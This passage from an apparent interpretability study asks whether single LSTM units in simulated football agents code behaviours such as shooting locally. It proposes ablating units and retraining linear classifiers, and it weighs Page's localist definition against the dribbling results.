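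| What the other units carry | Known only for the whole hidden state | Partly known, from maps of every unit's average response to a feature |
| What remains readable without the unit | Not tested | Not tested |
| What else the unit responds to | Not reported for the other features | Partly known, from plots of activity in different game situations |

Researchers could fill in the second row without playing any new games, by deleting the unit from the recordings and training the classifier again. For shooting, the linear classifier scores 0.93 with all the units and 0.81 on the raw observations. If its score fell to about 0.81 without the shooting unit, that unit would hold nearly all of what the network had added. If it stayed at 0.93, other units would carry the same information, either as copies or as a pattern across several units.

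The same test would show little about the on-the-ground unit. A classifier can easily detect falls from the raw observations, so it can also detect them from any hidden state that records the body's posture, even without a dedicated unit. If the classifier still scored high after the unit was deleted, that would show that the information is not confined to that unit, but not whether the network has a second on-the-ground signal or the classifier is inferring falls from posture.

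Page's definition also requires a unit for every familiar member of a class, and the obvious class here is the behaviours that the footballers practised in the drills. Dribbling is one of them, but even a linear classifier given the entire LSTM state detected it poorly, so no single unit with a threshold is likely to do much better. By this standard, the hidden state is probably not localist for the practised behaviours, even if it codes shooting locally.
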